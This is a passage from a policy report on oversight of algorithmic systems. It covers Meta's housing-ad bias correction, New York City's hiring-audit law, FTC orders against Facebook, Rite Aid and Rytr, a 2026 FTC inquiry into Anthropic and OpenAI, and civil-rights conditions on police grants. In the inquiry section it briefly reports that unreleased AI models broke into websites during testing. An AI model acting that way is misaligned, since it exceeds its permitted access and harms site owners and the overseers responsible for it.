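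Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10 points in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the system, it fell below 10 points in all 18 and below 5 in 15. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads with the system on, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the reduction in variance was large enough that the system very probably did what the settlement required.

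With the system on, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it. This is called *levelling down*, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. Meta had no reason under the targets to prefer splitting the budget, since they did not require total exposure to hold steady.

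### What the metric leaves out

Campaigns with fewer than 300 impressions are exempt from oversight. Data on some larger campaigns are incomplete because Meta omits impressions where it lacks the user's sex or location, or where the audience is too small to protect privacy. A small landlord's ads may therefore be the least supervised. They are also hard to correct, since the system has few chances to adjust when an ad runs briefly.

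An ad with 1,000 impressions counts the same as one with a million, so Meta could meet its targets on small ads while its biggest ads missed them. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from almost 33,000 political ads, whose sizes are public. If the 19 percent of ads allowed to miss the 10-point limit on race were the largest, they would account for 79 percent of all impressions in that sample. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but the reviewer's published totals would not rule it out. Separate targets for large and small campaigns would have ruled it out.

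The metric also counts impressions, not people. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) gives the example of an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, which is an even split by impressions.

Meta does not ask users their race, so all of its race figures are estimates based on surname, ZIP code and census statistics. It then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the probability required to count a user as a member of a group, though it considered Meta's 50 percent threshold reasonable. The method is likely to be least accurate for people whose names or addresses are unusual for their group, such as Black residents of mostly white suburbs.

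The 10-point limit is also loose for small groups. If Black users make up 15 percent of the eligible audience and receive 6 percent of the impressions, with the difference going to white users, the variance is 9 points. The ad passes, even though Black users received 60 percent fewer impressions than their proportional share.

The targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, although the Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children. Ads outside housing have no enforceable targets. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, reported that Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads by October 2023, which no court had ordered. The correction was much weaker for these ads in a test by Imana and colleagues. When they labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43 to 44 percent of its audience was Black, compared with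 55 to 60 percent when they labelled it as a job or credit ad and 60 to 65 percent when they gave it no label. They ran one ad on three audiences, so the test is weak evidence about the whole market.

### Expiry in June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the judge entered it. It could lapse without a hearing or a finding that it had succeeded. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or an early end, so it presumably expired on schedule. The Federal Trade Commission's current privacy order against Meta, by contrast, lasts 20 years.

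Public reporting stopped with five full reporting periods remaining. The department's case page lists five reviewer reports, the last updated in December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* had not been updated for a year by January 2026. Guidehouse may have kept sending reports to the parties, since the settlement required reviews but not their publication.

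Meta still limits how advertisers can target housing ads. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a developer guide updated in May 2026, states that these advertisers cannot target users by sex, ZIP code or age range, or use lookalike audiences. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded that Meta's help page on these ad categories was still in place in late August, two months after the settlement's end date.

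It is less clear whether the Variance Reduction System still runs. In July 2026, Meta's announcement of the system carried no notice that it had ended, but companies often leave old posts unchanged. Advertisers can check whether a targeting option is missing, but they can't see the system's bid adjustments. Researchers could repeat the paired test, which had a budget of only $20 an ad. If they found that the skew had returned, the government would have to bring a new case, and it has since repealed some of its disparate-impact rules.

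### Sampling and model updates

Meta's own totals covered every housing ad above the size limit, but a reviewer often has to judge a system from a sample. For example, Meta's software might mistake a housing ad for an ordinary one, which would leave it outside the targets. To estimate how often this happens, a reviewer could draw a random sample of the ads the software classed as ordinary and check each by hand.

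If the true error rate were 1 percent, each ad would have a 99 percent chance of being correct. The chance of finding no errors in *n* random ads would then be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 ads. A reviewer who checks about 300 random ads and finds no errors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. If the reviewer finds one error, the number needed rises to about 470.

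The reviewer has to draw the sample, because 300 cases picked by the company prove very little. The settlement required Meta to report every four months how many ads it had sampled and how many mistakes it had found in each direction, but it let Meta do the sampling. Even a low error rate can leave many housing ads undetected. If Meta classified a million ads as ordinary, a 1 percent error rate would mean that 10,000 of them were housing ads.

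The accuracy of the variance figures also depends on sample size, because Meta estimates each ad's eligible audience from a sample, normally of 6,000 users. Guidehouse treated 385 users as the minimum because that gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. This margin is standard for an opinion poll but wide here, since it is as large as the stricter variance limit. With 6,000 users, the margin is roughly 1.3 points. Guidehouse checked the ads with the smallest samples and concluded that they could not have changed the outcome.

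These findings apply only to the version of the model that was tested, because the calculation assumes that every case came from a system with the same error rate. If the company retrains the model the following week, the 300 clean cases don't show whether the new version is better or worse, and the reviewer needs a new sample to find out. A company that updates its model weekly would need 300 new checks every week to support the same claim.

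Meta's four-monthly figures partly dealt with this, because they measured what the system had done during the period. But the average could hide a bad update made in the last two weeks, and the settlement did not require Meta to tell the reviewer when it changed its delivery models. *Meta's 2026 Ads Rebuild* (Benini, 2026), a marketing agency's guide for advertisers, says Meta rebuilt its ads system around new components that year. The last published results, from 2024, are therefore poor evidence of how Meta delivers housing ads now, even if the Variance Reduction System is still in use.

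### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Meta had to look for housing ads that advertisers failed to declare. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 left employers to decide whether their hiring software was covered. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws anywhere to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

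The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then post nothing, without having to tell the city about that decision.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software or decided that the law did not cover theirs, and an outsider cannot tell which. Nearly all the posted audits showed selection rates for different groups close enough to pass a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have found a reason not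 to publish them.

The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

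Adding inspectors would have limited effect while nobody knows which employers use the software. The city could instead require every large employer to file a short statement on whether it scores applicants with software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the exemptions and estimate how many were wrong.

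## Federal Trade Commission orders: Facebook, Rite Aid and Rytr

New York City's inspectors had trouble enforcing the hiring law because they did not know which employers used the software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make a company hand over records before charging it with anything, and if the company settles, the resulting order often lasts 20 years. But the law behind most of these orders bans only unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks it for the first time usually pays no fine.

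### How a charge becomes an order

The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. An unfair practice is one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An AI company that advertised a safety test it never ran would be deceiving its customers. If it released an assistant that it knew leaked users' bank details, that might be an unfair practice even if the company had promised users nothing.

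When the commissioners have reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. The company can contest the complaint before an administrative law judge or sign a consent order, in which it admits nothing but gives up its right to have a court review the terms. The commission publishes the proposed order for 30 days of public comment before deciding whether to make it final. The commission can instead sue in federal court and settle through a consent decree.

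The choice between a consent order and a consent decree affects how hard a breach is to prove. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that the Justice Department usually brings the cases over consent orders and has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. If a company breaches a consent decree, the commission itself takes the case to the judge and needs clear and convincing evidence.

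Congress authorized fines for violating FTC orders and specific laws and rules, such as those on children's privacy, but not for violating the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. One justification is that "unfair" is so broad that a company may not know in advance whether a practice counts, whereas an order specifies what the company must stop doing. *Proportionality and Due Process*, a paper from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that penalties should be reserved for "clear, well-defined violations of the law".

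For decades the commission partly filled this gap by asking federal courts to make first-time offenders give up their profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute the commission had relied on did not allow this. The commission can still seek compensation for consumers after an administrative case, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, a standard that careless safety testing would rarely meet.

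Penalties for a second violation can also be modest. Gray points out that a court may count some breaches as a single violation. Even at $50,000 a day, a company that skipped a required test for a year would owe about $18 million. The penalty becomes large only if the court counts each deceived customer as a separate violation.

### Facebook's 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing it to be shared. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. The order barred the company from misrepresenting how far it shared users' information or what it did to check the apps that received it. Facebook also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and hire an outside assessor to report on the program every two years for 20 years.

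Within two years of the FTC's order against Facebook, a personality quiz app was collecting data about the people who installed it and about their Facebook friends, most of whom had never used it. Its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later estimated that the leak affected up to 87 million people. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a timeline by a privacy group whose complaint had helped start the original case, records that the commission did not charge Facebook with violating the order between 2012 and 2018.

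Facebook learned of the leak in December 2015. The company's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", the Daily Herald reported. Ortutay (2018), in *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*, wrote that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the leak. The report is harder to excuse if Facebook had, but even if it had not, PwC missed a leak that its client knew about for more than half of the period.

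### Why the assessments missed the leak

Facebook chose PwC, with the commission's approval, and paid for its assessments. An assessor that hopes to be hired again in two years has a reason to be lenient. William Kovacic, a former Republican commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

The scope of PwC's work was probably a bigger problem than its fee. Facebook had chosen a type of review called an *attestation*, as had Google under a similar 2011 order. In an attestation, management describes its controls and picks the criteria for judging them, and the assessor then looks for evidence that the controls exist and work as described. A security specialist whom Gray quotes compares this to athletes designing their own high-jump bar and a certifier confirming that they cleared it.

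In a simpler example that Gray also cites, an assessor may confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. An auditor at Facebook would have picked a sample of apps and traced where their users' data went. In the published versions of the Facebook and Google reports, Gray found no sign that either company had even mapped the flow of personal data.

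PwC did some testing. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes its statement that it "performed test procedures" on the controls. But Facebook had listed those controls itself, and auditors can call something as limited as an interview with an employee a test. The commission redacted so much of the reports that outsiders cannot tell what PwC did.

Gray had worked at the FTC but by then worked for DuckDuckGo, a competitor of Google, so the criticism is not entirely disinterested. However, *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same distinction between an audit against fixed criteria and an assessment against the company's own. Google's first assessment also covered a period when, the commission later alleged, Google misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking.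 Google paid $22.5 million over the alleged breach in 2012, but the published version of the assessment does not mention it.

The commission could have asked harder questions itself. Facebook had to submit its first assessment to the commission, but later ones only on request. Chicago's police monitor, by contrast, reports to a judge twice a year.

### The 2019 order

In March 2018, days after newspapers revealed the scale of the leak, the commission confirmed that it was investigating Facebook. In July 2019 it announced a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by using deceptive disclosures and settings to share users' information with apps their friends had downloaded. It also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

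The penalty equalled about a month of Facebook's revenue. The 2012 order had not prevented the second violation, but without it the commission could not have threatened a comparable fine.

The new order still lets Facebook select its assessor, with the commission's approval. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the assessor must now review Facebook's performance independently and may not base its conclusions on management's assertions. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the assessor meets a privacy committee of the board without managers present. The settlement papers, published by the FTC (2019), also give the Justice Department the same rights as the commission to obtain documents, monitor compliance and approve the assessor, so either agency can act if the other loses interest.

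The first report under these terms was more critical than PwC's had been. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* that the consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme but also called the order a watershed for the company. Facebook's privacy chief was more positive in Protti (2021), *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, writing that the agreement had already improved nearly every part of the company's approach.

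Facebook still chose the assessor, so the difference suggests that the duty to test independently matters more than who makes that choice. This is only one comparison, though, and any firm that followed PwC had good reason to be careful. The public still cannot judge the quality of the work. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* found that the released copy concealed even the numbers of documents Protiviti reviewed and people it interviewed.

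In May 2023 the commission cited the assessor's findings in a proposal to tighten the order. It also alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. The proposed terms would have banned Meta from making money on the data of users under 18. They would also have banned it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. This launch condition resembles the safety checks some people want before an AI company releases a model.

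Meta objected that the commission could not rewrite a settlement on its own. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the $5 billion settlement in 2020, ruled in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction to stop the commission. Meta then filed a second suit, arguing that the commission's structure was unconstitutional. In March 2024 another judge refused to halt the proceeding while that suit was pending. Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who had voted to start the proceeding, questioned whether the alleged violations were closely enough connected to the proposed ban on using minors' data. The commission does not appear to have adopted the changes.

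### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. When the software matched a customer to the company's watchlist, it sent an alert to employees' phones. The FTC (2023) alleged that the system wrongly flagged thousands of people between 2012 and 2020. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

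Many of the alleged failures were basic. *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, lists failures to test the software's accuracy, enforce image-quality standards, train employees properly and assess whether errors would fall more heavily on women or some racial groups. Some of the watchlist photos came from security cameras or employees' phones. The commission alleged that false matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas.

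The commission charged Rite Aid with unfairness, so it did not have to find a false promise. Rite Aid had hurt people with a system it had not tested, and customers could hardly avoid the injury because the company did not tell them about its use of the cameras. An agency could make the same argument about other AI systems that companies use on people without their knowledge.

Rite Aid agreed in December 2023 not to use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the photos and videos it had used in the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Its other duties included a security programme for personal information, outside assessments of it and a yearly certification by the chief executive.

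If Rite Aid later used facial recognition or another automated biometric system, it would have to assess the risks and test accuracy before deployment and at least once a year afterwards. The tests would have to check whether error rates differed by characteristics such as race, sex and age. The company would also have to notify people it added to a watchlist, investigate complaints and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. These terms are much more detailed than Facebook's duty to run a reasonable privacy programme. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* treats them as essential measures that other businesses should adopt.

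Rite Aid was also a repeat offender. In 2010 it settled charges that it failed to protect customers' medical information and employees' records, some of which turned up in open rubbish bins. The commission alleged in 2023 that the company had broken the 2010 order by failing to oversee the security of its service providers. But Rite Aid paid no penalty this time. It had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and a large fine would mostly have reduced what its other creditors recovered.

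The commission filed the case in federal court, so the settlement was a consent decree. It also needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Rite Aid left bankruptcy in 2024, filed again in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, with about three years of the ban left. It therefore probably never applied the detailed testing rules to a working system. A rival that took over one of its shops would not ordinarily be bound by the ban, and the companies that supplied the software were not parties to the settlement.

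### Deleting a model

Rite Aid must delete its models as well as the photos because a company that deletes only the photos keeps much of their value in the models trained on them. The commission had required similar deletion from Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and, in 2021, from Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition.

The threat of deletion is stronger than a small fine because the company loses the product as well as the data. Compliance is hard to check from outside, since model files can be copied and a vendor may hold another version. The commission has mainly ordered deletion where a company obtained or used the underlying data improperly. The remedy would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model that could be dangerous even if its developer had every right to the training data. A court might also find it disproportionate to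 destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if only a small part of the data was tainted.

### How the commission cancelled its order against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce product reviews from a few words of instruction. In September 2024 the FTC charged that the tool helped customers deceive the public and that offering it was itself an unfair practice. The FTC said in its complaint that the review feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use", and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission finalized an order that banned it from selling a service for generating reviews or testimonials.

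Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republicans on the five-member commission, dissented. Ferguson became chairman the next month. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, and in July his administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the commission to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the commission cancelled the Rytr order. It was the first such action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The vote was 2–0, and the commission had no other members at the time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

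Companies normally petition the FTC to change or cancel an order, but Rytr had not done so. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC used its power to reopen an order on its own initiative if the public interest requires it. The company usually gets notice and 30 days to answer. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived those rights, so the commission could act at once.

The commission cited both legal grounds and the need to encourage innovation. A business can be liable for supplying the means of deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The commission found that the complaint had alleged none of these. The tool could write an honest first draft, and the complaint cited no false review that anyone had published. Ferguson had warned in his dissent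 that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and word processors.

The missing example is a weakness in the original case. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because Rytr offered a feature specifically for reviews that could invent product details the user had never mentioned. The law also covers practices *likely* to cause injury, so the commission does not have to wait for proof of injury. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes the earlier majority's theory that the service was "likely to pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews". The ban left the rest of Rytr's writing service alone, so the burden on innovation looks small.

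No court had tested either view, because Rytr had given up judicial review when it settled. The commission cited no new facts about Rytr, but the commission's membership and policy had changed. An order that rests on a new legal theory is vulnerable to such changes, however well its terms are written.

When the commission tried to use the same power against Meta in 2023, the company opposed the change, which led to years of litigation. Rytr had every reason to agree to vacating its order, so no party was left to defend it, as with the Seattle and New Orleans police decrees. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, called the move unusual and read it as a limit on cases that rely on speculative misuse by customers.

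### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

Less than a year later, in the summer of 2026, the commission opened a broad inquiry into the largest AI companies. It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents involving their models. Some unreleased models had broken into websites during testing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

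On 14 October the commission sent each company a *civil investigative demand*, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The commission confirmed the demands the next day, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A company can ask the commissioners to narrow a demand, and the commission needs a court order to enforce one.

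On 26 October the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day and has warned them that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of early December, the commission does not appear to have filed a complaint against either company or announced a settlement.

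Deception would be the easiest charge to prove if the documents contradicted what a company had told the public about its safeguards. The request for marketing material suggests that investigators are looking for such contradictions. An unfairness charge would need evidence of actual or likely substantial injury, and a break-in that exposed personal data might qualify. Under the reasoning in Rytr, it would be harder to hold a laboratory responsible for what its customers do with a model unless it knew or had reason to know what they were doing.

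A settlement could still be demanding. Like Rite Aid's, it could require testing before deployment and every year afterwards, and the shutdown of any system whose risks the company cannot control. Like the 2019 Facebook order, it could require an assessor who may not rely on management's word. Gray points to two cases with stronger assessment terms. In a 2017 case against the rewards company Upromise, the commission gained the right to approve the assessor and the scope and design of the assessment. Its 2016 settlement with the supplement seller Herbalife let the commission object to the auditor's work plan and budget, and dismiss the auditor.

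Finding a suitable assessor for an AI laboratory might be difficult. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own testing policy, but few organisations can judge whether a test would reveal a dangerous capability. METR is one of them, and the commission is now investigating it.

The terms would also have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to maintain "reasonable" data security, because a judge could not tell what would violate it. A duty to develop AI "safely" would have the same defect. A company that settles gives up its right to appeal, but it can still argue, if the government later seeks a penalty, that a term is too vague to enforce.

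The FTC would have little financial leverage in the negotiations. Neither company appears to be under an earlier FTC order, so the commission could not threaten civil penalties for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, although another law might allow them. A company might still agree to strict terms to avoid a long public case, particularly while it is selling shares.

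A consent order with one laboratory would not bind the others. The commission can sometimes fine a company for conduct it has already condemned in a case against someone else, but only if it litigated that case to a final decision instead of settling it with a consent order. A settlement with Anthropic would therefore put no legal duty on OpenAI or other competitors, which could go on doing what Anthropic had agreed to stop.

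A later commission could also cancel a consent order with the company's agreement, as it did for Rytr. If the commission instead filed the settlement in federal court, as it did with Rite Aid, a judge would have to approve ending it early.

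## Civil rights and immigration conditions on police grants

The Federal Trade Commission can restrict a company that sells AI software, but not the police department that uses it. Many police departments, however, take Justice Department grants, which come with conditions. One is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. Title VI already applies to police software, so the government can use it without an AI statute, though the Justice Department has barely tried.

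### How an agency enforces Title VI

A police department accepts the condition by signing an *assurance*, a promise not to discriminate, when it applies for the grant. A 1987 law defines a funded programme to include all of the recipient department's operations, so the promise also covers activities the grant does not pay for. For example, a department with a small federal grant for radios must also obey Title VI when it uses software bought with local taxes.

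Anyone who believes that a department has discriminated can complain to the Justice Department, normally within 180 days. Investigators can also open a review without a complaint. If they find a violation, the government cannot simply stop paying. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcing the Antidiscrimination Mandates of Title VI and Title IX* sets out the steps that a number of federal appeals courts have treated as mandatory:

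1. The agency notifies the recipient of the alleged violation.
2. It tries to secure voluntary compliance.
3. If that fails, it offers a hearing much like a trial and makes an express finding on the record.
4. The head of the agency sends a full written report to the responsible committees of the House and Senate, then waits 30 days.

A regulation in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, also requires the attorney general's approval before the Justice Department cuts off its own grants. Even then, the agency may cut off only the programme, or the part of it, in which it found discrimination. It can instead ask a court to enforce the assurance.

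Congress deliberately made it difficult to cut off funding. The same procedure governs Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, and a government manual on that law describes ending funding as "a means of last resort". The manual, which appears in Justia's *Federal Funding Agency Methods to Enforce Compliance*, traces this approach to the 1964 Senate debate.

School desegregation was the great exception. In *Adams v. Richardson* (1972), a federal trial court found that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had started about 600 proceedings against school districts between 1964 and March 1970, before a policy change nearly stopped them. The Justice Department appears never to have run a comparable campaign against police departments. Most Title VI cases that produce a result end in a negotiated agreement, as pattern-or-practice suits do. But a police chief who knows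 that the department is very unlikely to lose its funding has less reason to make large concessions.

### Grants for predictive policing

*Predictive policing* software uses past records to recommend where to send officers, or to identify people it rates as likely to be involved in crime. It can discriminate without anyone intending it. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods use drugs at the same rate, but police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many drug arrests there. Software trained on those arrests will rate that neighbourhood as riskier and recommend still more patrols there, which will lead to more arrests for the next round of training.

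Federal money has helped pay for these tools, partly through the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grant Program, which divides money among states and localities by a formula based on population and violent crime. In April 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and seven other members of Congress asked the Justice Department whether it checked that the tools reduced crime, tested them for bias and required police to disclose their use, according to Wyden's office (2021). They also asked which police departments had spent grant money on the tools.

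The Justice Department admitted in its January 2022 reply that it had no "specific records" of this spending, as Gizmodo's *Justice Department Admits* reported. It had earlier named only two grantees to The Markup, the police in Newark, New Jersey, and Alhambra, California, according to an article that PogoWasRight reposted. The department could hardly check whether a tool violated Title VI without knowing which police departments had one.

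Outsiders could only estimate how much grant money went to predictive policing software. In *Letter to Attorney General Garland Re*, EPIC counted more than $57 million in grants to local police through the Justice Department's Smart Policing programmes. Those programmes also pay for many other things, so the amount spent on predictive software under them is probably much lower.

In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden, Representative Yvette Clarke and several colleagues asked the department to stop funding predictive policing until it could ensure that grantees would not use the tools in a discriminatory way. They argued in their letter, published by Wyden's office (2024), that Title VI applies to grantees that discriminate "even unintentionally" and obliges the department to review grantees periodically. The department had funded such systems since at least 2009, yet in its 2022 reply it mentioned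 no investigation of any city over their use. This does not prove there were none, but without a list of the tools, investigators would have had to rely on complaints from residents, who rarely know when software has influenced a patrol or a stop.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already found that some of the department's performance measures for Byrne grants lacked clarity and reliability. A local audit of LASER, a programme that Los Angeles police started with a Smart Policing grant, was more revealing. LASER scored people by their records and marked out areas for extra patrols. In March 2019 the inspector general of the city's police commission reported that officers had applied the scoring criteria inconsistently, and that the available data could not establish whether the programme had reduced crime. The police ended LASER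 the next month. A federal grant officer could have asked for evidence on both points years earlier, as a condition of renewing the grant.

### The 2022 policing order and its revocation

President Joe Biden's executive order on policing, signed in May 2022, called for a study of how police use facial recognition and predictive algorithms. It also directed agencies to use their discretionary grants to encourage state and local police to adopt the order's policies. This excluded most Byrne money, which is distributed by formula. EPIC (2022) urged that the study support the Justice Department's ongoing review of Title VI enforcement. It also asked for criteria for denying federal money to vendors whose products had a record of inaccuracy or bias, which would have been close to a funding condition.

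A second order, on AI, in October 2023 required the department to report on AI in criminal justice. Wyden and colleagues asked that the report include an inventory of predictive policing grants and an analysis of the tools' accuracy and risks, according to the senator's office. The report, which the department published in December 2024, discussed predictive policing and facial recognition and recommended safeguards, but recommendations do not bind a grantee until an agency writes them into the grant.

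President Donald Trump revoked both orders on 20 January 2025, less than seven weeks later, before that could happen. Police departments may still follow the report's advice, but they are not required to.

### The repeal of the disparate-impact rules

The lawmakers' argument that Title VI covers unintentional discrimination rested on regulations, not on the statute itself. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court treated Title VI as banning only intentional discrimination. For decades, agencies' regulations had also banned disparate impact, which means harmful differences in outcomes between groups, even without proof of intent. The Court held in the same decision that private people could not sue under those regulations, so only the agencies could enforce them.

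In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to reconsider the rules behind it. The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its own disparate-impact rules on 10 December. It did not invite public comment, relying on an exception for rules about grants and contracts, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. The department will also no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI, according to another firm's note, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June, saying that the change matched the statute's original meaning, avoided constitutional concerns and reduced compliance costs.

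The legal case for repeal is respectable, since *Sandoval* made it odd for regulations to forbid what the statute allows, but the consequences for policing software are severe. A complainant must now show that officials acted because of the racial effect, not merely that they knew about it and carried on. If a police chief buys a product, sees patrols concentrate in Black neighbourhoods and keeps using it because it seems to find crime, that probably does not meet the test. Error rates and arrest maps, the evidence an audit of the software would produce, no longer establish a violation of the Justice Department's Title VI rules.

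A later administration could restore the regulations, perhaps as quickly as this one removed them. Police departments deciding whether to pay for bias testing would then have to guess how long the restored regulations would last.

### Immigration terms in police grants, 2017 to 2021

Most of the modern law on what conditions an agency may add to a grant on its own comes from a dispute over immigration conditions on the same Byrne grants. Some states and cities, often called sanctuary jurisdictions, limit how much their police help federal immigration officers. In January 2017 Trump ordered action against them, and the Justice Department soon added three conditions to Byrne grants. Recipients had to certify that they complied with a federal law on sharing immigration information, give federal officers access to immigrants in their jails, and tell those officers, on request, when such prisoners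 would be released.

States and cities sued, arguing that Congress had never authorised these terms. In April 2018 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a nationwide order blocking the access and notice conditions (Congressional Research Service, *DOJ Grant Conditions Targeting Sanctuary Jurisdictions*, 2018). The Justice Department had relied on a clause that mentions "placing special conditions on all grants" among an official's duties. The court read the clause as referring only to powers granted elsewhere in the law. The First, Third and Ninth Circuits also ruled against the department.

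The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, disagreed in February 2020 and upheld all three conditions. Justia's *New York v. United States Department of Justice* (2020) summarises the reasoning on the first condition. The Byrne statute requires applicants to certify that they will comply with applicable federal laws, and the court thought the attorney general could name a particular law that the certification must cover. The court found support for the other two conditions in the statute's provisions on reporting and coordination with other agencies.

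The courts disagreed about how much to read into general wording. The Second Circuit read a duty to coordinate with affected agencies as permission to specify what coordination involves, while the other courts required something closer to explicit authority for each demand. States asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, but the parties dropped the cases in early 2021, after Biden took office, so the split remains.

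### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

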